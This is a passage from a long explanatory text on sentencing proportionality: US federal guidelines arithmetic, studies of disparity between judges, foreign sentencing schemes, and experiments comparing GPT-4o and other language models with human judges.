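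Predicting how much an offender will suffer in prison is difficult. A court can check a medical record, but it has no reliable test for general sensitivity to prison, and every offender has a reason to claim it. Privileged people, used to large houses and private bathrooms, may also suffer more in a cell, in which case a program that equalised suffering would give them shorter terms.

Two years in prison may not be twice as severe as one, so counting months may misstate severity. In *Happiness and Punishment* (2009), John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur reviewed evidence that prisoners partly adapt to prison, but that unemployment, illness and broken families keep hurting them after release, even after short terms. If so, any prison sentence, however short, causes much of the harm, and a longer one adds less than its length suggests.

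Researchers can ask people to rank punishments by severity, as they do crimes. In *What Punishes?* (1994), Joan Petersilia and Elizabeth Deschenes asked Minnesota prisoners to do this, and the prisoners rated long periods of intensive supervision as more severe than short prison terms. Many politicians would have assumed the opposite. The result suggests that penalties can be ranked, though prisoners and voters may rank them differently.

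### Joining the two scales

Suppose, then, that everyone accepts one ranking of crimes and one ranking of penalties. Two legislatures could still write these codes:

| Crime | Mild scale | Harsh scale |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1 week | 1 year |
| Robbery | 1 month | 5 years |
| Murder | 1 year | 30 years |

Both scales punish more serious crimes more severely and equally serious crimes equally. Yet the thief under the harsh scale serves as long as the murderer under the mild one. The spacing between sentences also differs, with the murderer getting twelve times the robber's sentence on one scale and six times on the other.

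Von Hirsch would let each legal system set the ends of its punishment scale, because he thinks that how much punishment expresses a given amount of blame is partly a convention. This freedom has limits, since imprisoning petty thieves for years would mean placing very little value on their liberty, and imprisoning murderers for only a week would mean failing to take killing seriously. Between the ends, penalties should follow the ranking of crimes by gravity, and von Hirsch includes spacing in that ranking. If robbery is much worse than theft and only slightly worse than burglary, the gaps between their penalties should reflect those differences.

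Ryberg examined this answer in *The Ethics of Proportionate Punishment* (2004) and found that it doesn't settle how severe the whole scale should be. If blame is a matter of convention, people who grow up under the harsh scale will see 30 years as the proper expression of how wrong murder is, just as people under a milder scale will see one year that way. To reject the harsh scale as undeserved, von Hirsch has to judge that a year is too much for a theft, which is a judgement of cardinal proportionality. He might instead rely on parsimony or crime prevention to choose the scale's overall severity. Ryberg allows in his later article that a retributivist may bring in such considerations, but insists that a complete theory must still specify how to punish particular crimes.

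The survey evidence slightly supports von Hirsch. Among people who read Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's original descriptions, half chose the same response to the theft of the pies, and 66% chose the same sentence for the murder of the child. Agreement was much weaker for the crimes in between. People may therefore find it easier to fix the ends of the scale than the middle. But the options ran from no liability to death, so answers had to bunch at those limits, and Americans, whose law includes life sentences and the death penalty, may simply have chosen the harshest punishment it allows.

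### How much a ranking can settle

Robinson thinks the ranking of crimes determines more than Ryberg allows. He argues that once a society has chosen a maximum punishment, as every society must, the order of crimes will fix the sentence for each. His reason, given in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, is that there are many distinguishable cases and only a limited number of meaningfully different punishments, so each case must end up with a specific one. Robinson (2003) uses the same reasoning in *The A.L.I.'s Proposed Distributive Principle of 'Limiting Retributivism'* against the view that desert supplies only vague outer limits.

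Robinson's argument works only when there are nearly as many crimes to rank as there are meaningfully different punishments. If 24 crimes each need their own place, in the right order, on the menu of 30 options, six options stay empty, so each crime can go in any of seven places. The twelfth crime from the bottom could get anything from 6 to 12 years. If the court can choose any whole number of months up to 25 years, there are 301 options, and each crime has 278 possible places.

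Magnitude scores appear to solve this problem because they contain information about spacing. A designer could fix murder at 30 years and make the other sentences proportional to the 1977 scores. The first row below shows the resulting sentences, using the scores for a fatal stabbing, an armed robbery of $1,000 and a shop theft of $1,000.

| Rule | Shop theft | Armed robbery | Fatal stabbing |
|---|---|---|---|
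| Proportional to the score | 77 months | 98 months | 360 months |
| Proportional to the score squared | 16 months | 27 months | 360 months |
| Proportional to the score cubed | 3 months | 7 months | 360 months |

Hardly anyone would send a shoplifter to prison for more than six years. Squaring or cubing the scores gives more familiar sentences, and there is a case for doing so if people compress large differences when they put numbers on them. Psychologists can check for compression when people rate the brightness of lights, because a meter records the actual brightness, but no meter exists for the gravity of robbery. A designer who picks the cube because three months sounds about right for shoplifting is relying on an opinion about the deserved sentence and taking only the ranking of crimes from the survey.

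### What the evidence supports

For ordinary violence and theft, the ranking of crimes by gravity has far better support than any absolute amount of punishment. A designer could reasonably build that ranking into V as a constraint and reject any set of sentences that punished the drill thief more than the murderer. The surveys provide no comparable grounds for choosing between the mild and harsh scales, and only weak grounds for the ranking itself when a case involves drugs or other disputed offences.

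The ranking would look less secure if new research found that people disagreed about real cases drawn at random from court files, with the ambiguities left in. Amounts would look more secure if researchers adjusted for each person's general harshness and found that the answers then matched closely, because a legislature would then have to choose only one number, the overall level of harshness.

The most useful test would vary the range of penalties people can choose from. Researchers could offer one group penalties up to ten years in prison and another group penalties up to death, and run the same study in countries whose courts differ in severity. If people gave the robber about the same sentence every time, that would be some reason to think they shared a view of what robbery deserves. If they picked whatever penalty was a third of the way up the list, their answers would again show only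 how they rank the crimes, not how much punishment they think each deserves.

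## What happened when sentencing rules became tables and points

American federal judges have used a numerical table to work out sentences since November 1987, even though the evidence about what crimes deserve is much stronger for ranking them than for setting amounts of punishment. No other attempt to write desert and proportionality into a rule has been applied for so long to so many real cases. Courts sentenced 61,678 people under the guidelines in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026).

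### The federal table

The table has 43 rows, one for each offence level, and six columns, one for each criminal history category. A court starts from a base level for the crime and raises or lowers it for particular facts. It sets the category by counting points for the offender's earlier sentences. Each cell holds a range in months. In an example from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), level 15 and category III give 24 to 30 months. Congress wanted similar offenders to get similar sentences, so it required that the top of a range exceed the bottom by no more than 25 per cent or six months, whichever is greater. Where the bottom is 30 years or more, the top may be life.

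Above the lowest rows, every two levels raise the bottom of the range by about a quarter, so six levels roughly double it. For a first offender, the range starts at 33 months at level 20, 63 at level 26 and 121 at level 32. Adding levels is therefore closer to multiplying the sentence than to adding a fixed number of months. A fact worth five levels, such as a gun, adds 15 months to the minimum for someone at level 15 and 51 months for someone at level 27. The drafters decided that the same gun deserves over three times as much extra punishment in the graver crime, but nobody would notice this from reading the rule about guns.

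The choice of 43 levels had little to do with research. Hoffman had proposed 18 levels as an alternative to the 360 in Robinson's rejected draft. Eighteen is the fewest that can run from no prison to life if every range stays within the width limit and starts where the previous one ends: 0–6 months, 6–12, 12–18, 18–24, 24–30, 30–37 and so on. The Commission was running out of time, so it compromised by taking Hoffman's scale, adding three levels for minor offences and one for life imprisonment, and inserting 21 more so that neighbouring ranges overlapped.

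The Commission argued that overlapping ranges would discourage lawyers from disputing whether a fraud had brought in $10,000 or $11,000. Hoffman calculated the ranges for a first offender who had planned such a fraud and led others in it, and found 12 to 18 months for $10,000 and 15 to 21 for $11,000. A defendant who expects the bottom of the range therefore faces three more months at the higher figure, and has a reason to dispute the extra $1,000. Hoffman also pointed out that the drug table moved in steps of two levels because the commissioners had thought a table with single-level steps would be too long. He argued that two-level steps were fine enough for money as well.

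The Commission later adopted two-level steps for fraud, which made disputes over losses near a threshold matter more. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2005), a loss of exactly $10,000 added two levels and a loss of $10,001 added four. Under the present table, both losses add two levels, and lawyers argue over the $9,000 and $20,000 thresholds.

Hoffman thought 22 levels would be enough, partly because people could remember what belonged at each. The federal parole guidelines had only eight levels. Bank robbery was at level 5 without injury, 6 with injury and 7 with serious injury, and murder was at 8. Anyone could check that order against their own sense of how serious the crimes were. By contrast, Hoffman wrote that few people who used the sentencing guidelines every day could name a typical level 27 offence.

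### The getaway driver's range

Suppose the robbers took $8,000, one of them showed the shop assistant a gun, and federal prosecutors charge the getaway driver with robbery. A judge using the manual in force since 1 November 2026 might calculate her sentencing range like this.

| Step | Levels | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base level for robbery | 20 | Looking it up |
| A robber showed a gun | +5 | Judgement: did he merely show it or threaten someone in particular with it? |
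| $8,000 taken | 0 | Arithmetic: increases start above $25,000 |
| The assistant was bruised | 0 | Judgement: was the injury "significant"? |
| Her smaller role | −2 | Judgement: how much less to blame was she than the others? |
| Guilty plea and acceptance of responsibility | −3 | Judgement, and a request from the prosecutor for the third level |
| First-offender reduction | 0 | Judgement: does the gunman's threat count as hers? |
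| Total | 20 | Arithmetic |
| Range in category I | 33–41 months | Looking it up |

The gun and the money count against a getaway driver in an armed bank robbery, even if the driver stayed in the car. William Wilkins, the first chairman of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, and John Steer, its general counsel, defended this approach in a 1990 article that appears in the Commission's *Reprint Series* (1992). They quote an official example in which the driver is accountable for the stolen money because he helped to take it, and for the teller's injury because he could reasonably have foreseen it.

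Other judges could apply the same rules differently and reach different ranges using the same arithmetic. A judge who found that the gunman had aimed at the assistant, and that the driver was no less to blame than the average participant, would reach level 23 and a range of 46 to 57 months. A judge who gave the driver both the largest reduction for her role and the first-offender reduction would reach level 16 and a range of 21 to 27 months.

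The prosecutor's choice of charges can affect the sentence even more. A separate federal statute punishes showing a gun during a violent crime with at least seven years in prison, on top of any other sentence. If the driver knew about the gun beforehand and the prosecutor added this charge, the guideline's five levels for the gun would no longer apply, and her range would become 18 to 24 months. Adding the statute's 84-month minimum would bring her total to 102 to 108 months.

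The calculation leaves out her child. The U.S. Sentencing Commission explains that Congress told it to reflect the "general inappropriateness" of considering family ties when recommending prison terms. Judges made exceptions even when the guidelines were binding. In *United States v. Johnson* (1992), a federal appeal court upheld a 13-level reduction for a hospital payroll clerk who had taken part in a fraud and was solely responsible for four young children. The judges were reluctant to do great harm to children who depended on her, but they did not think the children made her less culpable. They considered the mother's desert separately from the harm to her family, and a formula for mercy can easily confuse the two.

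### Where the levels came from

The Commission based most of the levels on past sentences, so the original guidelines were partly a predictive sentencing model of the kind Chiao proposed, with the results published as rules. *Fifteen Years of Guidelines Sentencing* (Hofer, Loeffler and colleagues, 2004), an official evaluation, reports that the Commission then raised the penalties for fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion because courts had punished these crimes less than thefts of similar amounts.

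In 1986 Congress set minimum sentences for drug offences by weight, and treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. The Commission built that ratio into its own drug table, but later concluded that it produced sentences out of proportion to the relative harm of the two drugs, including long terms for many street-level sellers. It asked Congress to change the law. Congress reduced the ratio in 2010, and the current table treats 25.2 kilograms of crack like 450 kilograms of powder, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The reduction can't be explained by any discovery about how wrong it is to sell crack.

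Punishment became much harsher under the guidelines. The typical federal felon sentenced in 1984 served just under 25 months, and one sentenced in 2002 could expect to serve almost 50. By 2002, 86 per cent of offenders went to prison, and the share who received simple probation had fallen to a third of its 1987 level. Congress caused part of this change by enacting the drug minimums and abolishing parole, which meant that prisoners served at least 85 per cent of their sentences, up from an average of 58 per cent. But Hofer and colleagues compared trends for different crimes and concluded that the guidelines also contributed substantially.

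### Differences between judges

The guidelines were meant mainly to make sentences depend less on which judge imposed them. Researchers can test whether they did because many federal courts assign cases to judges at random. Over enough cases, judges in the same courthouse should get a similar mix, so differences between their average sentences must come mostly from the judges.

James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith used this method in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). The average sentences of two typical judges in the same courthouse differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, under the guidelines in 1988–93. In another 1999 study, Paul Hofer, Kevin Blackwell and Barry Ruback compared sentences from 1984–85 with sentences from 1994–95. The judge's identity accounted for 2.32 per cent of the variation in the earlier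 period and 1.24 per cent in the later one.

Both studies found an improvement, though a smaller one than the rhetoric of reform might suggest. Both could also miss some disagreement between judges. If one judge is harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs, and a colleague is the reverse, their averages may match even though nearly every defendant would have received a different sentence from the other judge. Comparing randomly assigned judges also cannot show what prosecutors do before a case reaches court. Hofer and colleagues list reducing unwarranted disparity among the goals the reform partly achieved.

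Kate Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes doubted that the original problem had been well defined. Wright's *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions* summarises their argument that nobody can identify unwarranted disparity without first deciding which facts are relevant, which depends on the purpose of the sentence. A fact that matters to a judge who wants to deter may not matter to one who wants to incapacitate. They are right that different sentences for similar offenders need not be a mistake. But the driver did not choose her judge, and she can fairly complain if her sentence depends on which legitimate purpose that judge favours.

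### *Booker* and the advisory table

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the table advisory. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack with intent to distribute it. On the facts before the jury, his range went up to 262 months. The judge then found that Booker had probably dealt in another 566 grams and obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years. By five votes to four, the justices held that a binding range could not rest on facts that no jury had found. As a remedy, a different majority of five still required judges to calculate the range but let them impose a sentence outside it.

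The justices objected to who had decided the facts. They did not hold that desert cannot be expressed in numbers. A legislature could have kept a binding table by letting juries decide every fact in the driver's calculation.

The ruling also gave researchers a second experiment by making the 1987 guidelines advisory. In *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010), Ryan Scott studied 2,262 sentences from the federal courthouse in Boston and found that the judge's effect on sentence length had doubled. In cases with no mandatory minimum, the three most lenient judges gave average sentences of 25.5 months or less, and the two most severe gave 51.4 months or more. Scott's study covered only ten judges, but Crystal Yang found a similar change among more than 600,000 defendants nationwide in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014).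 Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average got 2.8 extra months. After later rulings confirmed judges' freedom, the figure was 5.9 months. Differences between judges shrank when the table became binding and grew when it stopped being binding, which is good evidence that the table had limited them.

In fiscal year 2003, judges passed about 69 per cent of federal sentences within the recommended range, but in recent years the share has been somewhat under half. Commission figures for fraud and theft in fiscal year 2022, reproduced in the Wall Street Prison Consultants' *Theft, Property Destruction, and Fraud Offenses* (2024), imply that about 40 per cent of those sentences fell within range. When judges leave the range, they usually go below it.

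A judge who departs from the range can impose probation instead of a shorter or longer prison term. *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals* (Tymkovich, August 2026) concerns Moon Seals, who had pleaded guilty to threatening members of Congress. His level of 20 and category of I put him in the same cell as the driver, with a range of 33 to 41 months. The prosecution and the probation office asked for probation, and the judge reluctantly agreed. Within days, Moon Seals threatened a former official. Following the table would have kept him in prison, but it would also have imprisoned many people in that cell who would not have reoffended.

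### The changes of 2025 and 2026

For most of its history, the manual also listed grounds for departing from the range, including unusual family circumstances. After *Booker*, judges relied less and less on this list and more on section 3553(a), which lets them consider almost anything about the offender. In November 2025 the Commission deleted most of the departures, along with its policy statements on age, health, family and other personal characteristics. It intended the change to be "outcome neutral", because judges may still rely on the same facts under section 3553(a).

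A federal judge now sentences in two steps, first calculating the guideline range and then deciding whether the statute calls for a different sentence. The calculation covers the crime and the offender's role, plea and record. Almost everything a judge might call mercy enters at the second step, and nobody has assigned it a number. A program that automated only the first step would apply the rules correctly but leave out facts such as whether the offender has a child.

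For its 2026 amendments, the U.S. Sentencing Commission reviewed the 298 facts that can change the level for particular crimes and deleted 26 that no court had applied in five years. One of these, a death during an aircraft hijacking, had added five levels. The Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment* predicts that the deletions will not affect sentences. Robinson's critics had worried that a full list of harms would be unmanageable, and the manual kept these unused entries from such a list for decades.

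Inflation had meanwhile made the fraud table harsher without anyone deciding to do so. The dollar thresholds dated from 2015, so each year the same level of punishment applied to a slightly smaller real loss. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the thresholds by between a third and three-fifths. A fraud that cost its victims $120,000 now adds six levels instead of eight. With a base level of 7 and no other adjustments, a first offender's range falls from 18–24 months to 12–18. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Briefing Video Transcript* (2026) estimates that the change would have lowered the offense level for 37 per cent of the people sentenced under this guideline in fiscal year 2024. Someone has to update the dollar amounts in a formula for inflation, whereas a judge who sentences by feel adjusts for it without thinking.

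In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a simpler loss table and new adjustments for the offender's culpability and the harm to victims, but it left both out of the package it sent to Congress. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the simpler table and the inflation adjustment together would have affected 66 per cent of the people sentenced under the guideline. Loss is still the main measure of how serious a fraud is. It excludes emotional distress and damage to reputation, and the judge need only make a reasonable estimate of it.

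Still, the fraud guideline no longer has the defect that Robinson described with his two widows and forty widows. It now adds two levels if at least one victim suffered substantial financial hardship, four if five did and six if 25 did. An offender who ruined two widows by taking $100,000 from each would be at level 17, or 24 to 30 months. One who took $5,000 from each of forty widows would be at level 21, or 37 to 46 months, if the loss was a substantial hardship for at least 25 of them. If it was not, he too would be at level 17. The guideline now counts victims as well as dollars, but this requires another judgement about what hardship is.

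### England, the Netherlands and China

Other countries have put numbers on different parts of the decision.

| Scheme | What has a number | How the facts combine | Who can depart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Crimes and most adjustments | Add levels, then convert them to months | The judge, with reasons |
| England and Wales | Starting points, ranges and the discount for a plea | The judge weighs most facts without numbers | The judge, if following the guideline would be unjust |
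| Dutch prosecutors, 1999–2015 | Every listed fact | Add points, then discount high totals | The prosecutor; judges were never bound |
| China | Starting points and percentages | Multiply some percentages and add others | The judge by up to 20 per cent, a court committee beyond that |

An English judge first places the crime in a category according to culpability and harm. In the guideline for street robbery and less sophisticated robberies of businesses, showing a gun is a sign of high culpability, and playing a limited role under someone else's direction is a sign of low culpability. Both apply to the getaway driver, so the guideline requires the judge to balance them. If the judge settles on medium culpability and medium harm, the starting point is four years, within a range of three to six. If culpability is low instead, the starting point is two years, within a range of one to four.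 The judge then adjusts the sentence for other facts. The guideline lists being the sole carer of a dependent relative among the reasons for leniency but gives no figure for the reduction. An early guilty plea reduces the sentence by a third.

If the judge reduced four years to three for her child and clean record, she would get two years after the discount for her plea, but if the judge reduced two years to 18 months, she would get one. The English method includes the child as a factor, unlike the American calculation, but lets the judge decide how much weight to give it. The law normally requires judges only to stay within the range for the whole offence, which for this kind of robbery runs from a community order to 12 years. Even so, Jose Pina-Sánchez and Robin Linacre found that assault sentences became somewhat more consistent after a new guideline took effect in 2011.

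Dutch prosecutors went nearly as far as Robinson had wanted. Their guidelines, called Polaris, gave each common crime a number of points and added more for facts such as a weapon, an injury or a previous conviction. The user answered questions in a program called BOS, which calculated the total. The prosecutor then used the total to choose what to offer the suspect or demand in court. One point was worth about €22 in fines, two hours of unpaid work or one day in custody. The prosecutors had simply set the exchange rate between kinds of punishment that Robinson's sanction units needed. Critics who think the values involved are incommensurable say there is no correct figure for that rate.

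The Dutch points system also made punishment grow more slowly than the point total. The first 180 points counted in full, points from 181 to 540 counted half, and any above that counted a quarter. A suspect with 400 points would therefore face 180 + 110 = 290 days, and one with 800 would face 180 + 180 + 65 = 425 days. Doubling the points lengthened the sentence by less than half. In the American table, by contrast, each extra level adds more months than the one before. Both systems punish more harm more severely, and so satisfy ordinal proportionality, but they space the penalties in opposite ways. In 2015 the Dutch prosecution service replaced the points with simpler guidelines that left prosecutors more room for judgement.

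Chinese courts start from a term set by the basic facts of the crime, raise it for facts such as the amount stolen, and then apply percentages. Under guidance that China's highest court and chief prosecution office issued together in 2021, an accomplice with a secondary role gets 20 to 50 per cent off, and someone who admits the crime and accepts the punishment gets up to 30 per cent off. The guidance also has a rule on whether to add percentages or apply them in turn, the choice that troubled Australia's High Court. Judges first apply the percentages for certain facts, including a secondary role, and then add up the percentages for the others and apply the total to the remaining term. Suppose the driver had taken part in an ordinary robbery without a gun, with a base term of 48 months. A reduction of 40 per cent for her role leaves 28.8 months, and 30 per cent off that for her admission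 leaves about 20. Adding the two percentages would have left about 14.

The judge may then adjust the result by up to 20 per cent in light of the whole case, here to between about 16 and 24 months. A judge who thinks even the adjusted sentence is unjust must refer the case to the court's adjudication committee. The designers evidently expected the calculation to give the wrong result in some cases, and limited how far one judge could correct it. The 20 per cent adjustment allows a little mercy, but not enough to release a mother who would otherwise go to prison for 20 months.

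### Software that does the sums

Soon after its guidelines took effect, the US Sentencing Commission wrote a program called ASSYST to help apply them. Eric Simon and Gerry Gaes described it at a 1989 conference on artificial intelligence and law. The user, often a probation officer, chose the guideline and entered which adjustments applied. The program applied them in the right order, handled convictions on several charges, counted the points for criminal history and found the range. This prevented arithmetic mistakes from lengthening a prison sentence.

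The tables and points left every judgement in the driver's calculation to a person. Someone still had to decide what the gunman had done with the gun and how small her role was, and those decisions could move the bottom of her range from 21 months to 46. The Commission now publishes its manual as an app with tools to help people apply it, but the judgements are still largely left to them. Thomsen, who counts sentencing guidelines as an early kind of algorithm, expects any automated system to leave a good deal to people, because prosecutors would still choose the charges and judges would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances.

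A newer program could read the case file and propose answers to those questions, but the guidelines do not always settle what the questions mean. In October 2026, after the guidelines had been in use for 39 years, the Supreme Court heard argument on whether judges must defer to the Commission's commentary when interpreting them. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that the justices seemed reluctant to end that deference, partly because thousands of prisoners might then ask for new sentences.

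### Resistance to rules, or severity and politics

When judges leave the guideline range, they mostly go below it, and they do so especially often where Congress has raised the penalties itself. Congress had repeatedly made the guideline for possessing, receiving or distributing child pornography harsher, and the Commission found in a 2021 report that only 30 per cent of sentences under it in fiscal year 2019 fell within the range. One of the increases, for using a computer, applied in over 95 per cent of cases, so it lengthened nearly everyone's sentence and no longer distinguished worse offenders from others. Stith and Cabranes thought the guidelines were bound to fail because nobody can reduce a judge's work to rules drafted in the abstract, but if that were the main trouble, judges should leave the range about equally often whatever the crime, and go above it as readily as below it.

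Minnesota's history also suggests that a table need not be harsh. When the state adopted its sentencing grid in 1980, its commission treated the number of prison places as a limit, so a longer term for one crime had to come with a shorter term for another. Looser rules evidently do not keep politics out of sentencing. English guidelines leave judges much more freedom than the federal table did, but David Gauke's review of sentencing for the British government found in 2025 that decades of political pressure had driven up prison terms there too.

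Some of the values that judges were supposed to protect from rules can be written into rules. In 2025 the Commission capped the offence level for people with small roles in drug trafficking, so that the weight of the drugs no longer overrides their lesser guilt. Another drug rule, which Congress ordered in 2010, takes off two further levels for someone with a minimal role who acted out of fear or for a partner or relative, received no money and knew little about the scheme. A getaway driver who helped an older brother because she had always depended on him is in a very similar position, but the reduction applies only to drug offences. She has to rely on the judge because no one has added an equivalent to the robbery guideline.

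The claim that values are hard to write as rules is stronger for a fact like the driver's having a small child. American drafters excluded it on Congress's instructions, English drafters listed it without giving it a weight, and the Chinese scheme leaves a margin in which a judge might allow for it. None of the three schemes specifies how many months to take off a sentence because a small child would lose her mother to prison.

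## How judges and machines sentence the same case

Sentencing tables leave judges to decide how much the driver's child should count, so a program would have to learn this from past sentences. It can do so only if judges treat such facts fairly consistently. Court records are poor evidence of consistency because a long sentence may reflect a harsh judge or a serious crime. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving many judges the same case file.

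### Fifty judges, twenty files

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent the same 30 presentence reports to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont over six weeks. Twenty were real reports that the researchers had chosen as typical of the courts' work, with names and places changed. The table shows the prison terms in four of these cases, excluding any additional fines and probation.

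| Crime | Harshest | 12th harshest | Middle | 12th most lenient | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion and related offences | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 7½ years | 5 years |
| Income tax offence | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 6 months | Probation | Probation | Probation |

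In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all. In the bank robbery case, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave five years, so a few eccentric judges cannot explain the spread.

The judges never met these offenders, and they knew that nobody would serve the sentences. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might have made the judges less careful and so exaggerated their disagreement. But judges with more than five years' experience disagreed about as much as the rest, even over familiar kinds of crime. Parole would have narrowed the gaps in time served. The extortionist could have applied for release after a year under the most lenient sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest.

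Almost all the judges were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others, and Partridge and Eldridge found no pattern that explained the variation. A court system therefore could not fix these disparities by telling its harshest judges to reduce every sentence by a fixed percentage.

### Error and reasonable disagreement

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein discuss a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average for the same offender. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 3.4 years. About half of the variation came from some judges being harsher overall, and the other half from judges ranking the cases differently, as most of the judges in the 1974 study did.

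Variation in sentences for the same case can reflect disagreement between judges as well as error. Suppose a judge gives the getaway driver 12 months in March, then gives her 24 in September after receiving the same file with the names changed. No theory of punishment supports both sentences. But if one judge gives 12 months both times and a colleague gives 24 both times, they may just disagree about deterrence or mercy. The 1974 judges saw each file only once, so we can't tell from their sentences how much of the spread was error and how much was disagreement.

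Other research suggests that both kinds are common. Forst and Rhodes (1982), in *Federal Probation*, reported a survey in which federal judges disagreed about the purposes of sentencing, and a Senate committee later cited figures from the same research. A quarter of the judges thought rehabilitation extremely important, while 19 per cent thought it no more than slightly important. About a quarter rated just deserts very or extremely important, and 45 per cent rated it slightly important or not important at all.

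Irrelevant numbers can also easily cause plain errors in sentencing. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German lawyers roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either three or nine, before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Lawyers who rolled three gave about five months on average, and those who rolled nine nearly eight. The experiment was small, but *Man and machine* lists several others in which irrelevant numbers swayed judges.

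Judges may also weigh fewer facts than they say. *Man and machine* describes an experiment on bail by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, in which a rule using two factors best fit the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A program could easily copy this shortcut, but it would lack the careful weighing that makes judges seem worth copying.

Averaging removes much of the error. If sentences for one file have a standard deviation of 3.4 years, the average from 50 judges has a standard deviation of about six months (3.4 ÷ √50), so it will usually fall within a year of the average for all judges. Judges are therefore consistent enough for a program to learn their average sentence in a common kind of case, though any one judge would be a poor model. The average also blends their reasonable disagreements.

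A model that copies judges' bail decisions can do better than the judges. *Man and machine* reports that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict which defendants New York judges would release, and that following it would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. The model applied the judges' usual policy without their lapses. The researchers could count this as an improvement because New York judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to return to court. Thomsen pointed out that sentencing has no such test of improvement.

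### GPT-4o hears a war-crimes appeal

The best-known comparison of a language model with judges also uses identical files. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal, based on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a military leader, had given supplies to forces that committed war crimes. The outcome depended on whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

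The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read an earlier decision that supported upholding the conviction, and others read one that supported overturning it. Some read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The defendant's character was irrelevant to the legal question. Spamann and Klöhn later ran the experiment with law students.

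For *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the four versions of the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times each. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Earlier decision supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
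| Overturning | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Judges were much more likely to uphold the conviction when the man was unsympathetic. GPT-4o was slightly less likely to do so, but the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o and the students followed the earlier decision, while the judges as a group did not. GPT-4o's written reasons always supported its decision, whereas three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result.

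The evidence about GPT-4o is stronger than the evidence about the judges. With 31 judges spread over four versions, each percentage is based on about eight people, so a few different votes would have changed the results considerably. Nearly all the effect of sympathy comes from the first two rows. The judges were also more likely to uphold the sympathetic man's conviction when the earlier decision favoured him, which makes little sense under any theory of judging.

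A more important limit for sentencing is that the judges and GPT-4o decided whether a conviction was lawful, not how long a prison term should be. Remorse does not change what the law of war crimes requires, but many legal systems let a judge consider it when setting a sentence. The finding that Horvat's regret did not affect GPT-4o's decisions is therefore weak evidence that the getaway driver's regret would not affect a sentence it set.

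Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. Telling it to consider sympathy did not work, and neither did telling it to adopt legal realism, the view that judges do and should respond to policy and morality as well as rules. It still upheld Horvat's conviction every time, and used policy arguments to defend the existing rule. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it was more likely to approve the conviction if the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of how the judges responded.

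None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a program trained on judges' published opinions would have trouble learning how sympathy affects their decisions. It could still learn this from the outcomes if the records described the defendants well enough.

### Newer models

Posner and Saran ran the experiment 14 more times, using different settings for GPT-4o and six other models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 12 of these runs, the model behaved more like the students than the judges. But some of the other models did respond to sympathy. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant in both of its runs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant in one of its two runs.

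By Posner and Saran's account, the cues were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. This casts doubt on their suggestion that GPT-4o missed the cues because it could read only summaries of the longest documents.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the most awkward result because its decisions changed with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At one temperature, it followed the earlier decision and also favoured the sympathetic man. At a slightly lower temperature, it tended to decide against the earlier decision, and sympathy had no effect. People disagree about whether remorse should influence a judge, but few would say its influence should depend on a technical setting. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

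The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI "Judges" Compare to Human Ones?* describes a further experiment, which Posner discussed in an April 2026 lecture. Human judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made none. This is good evidence that models can apply a settled rule, including most of the federal sentencing table, but little evidence of how they weigh desert against mercy, because no rule settles that.

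### Changing one fact at a time

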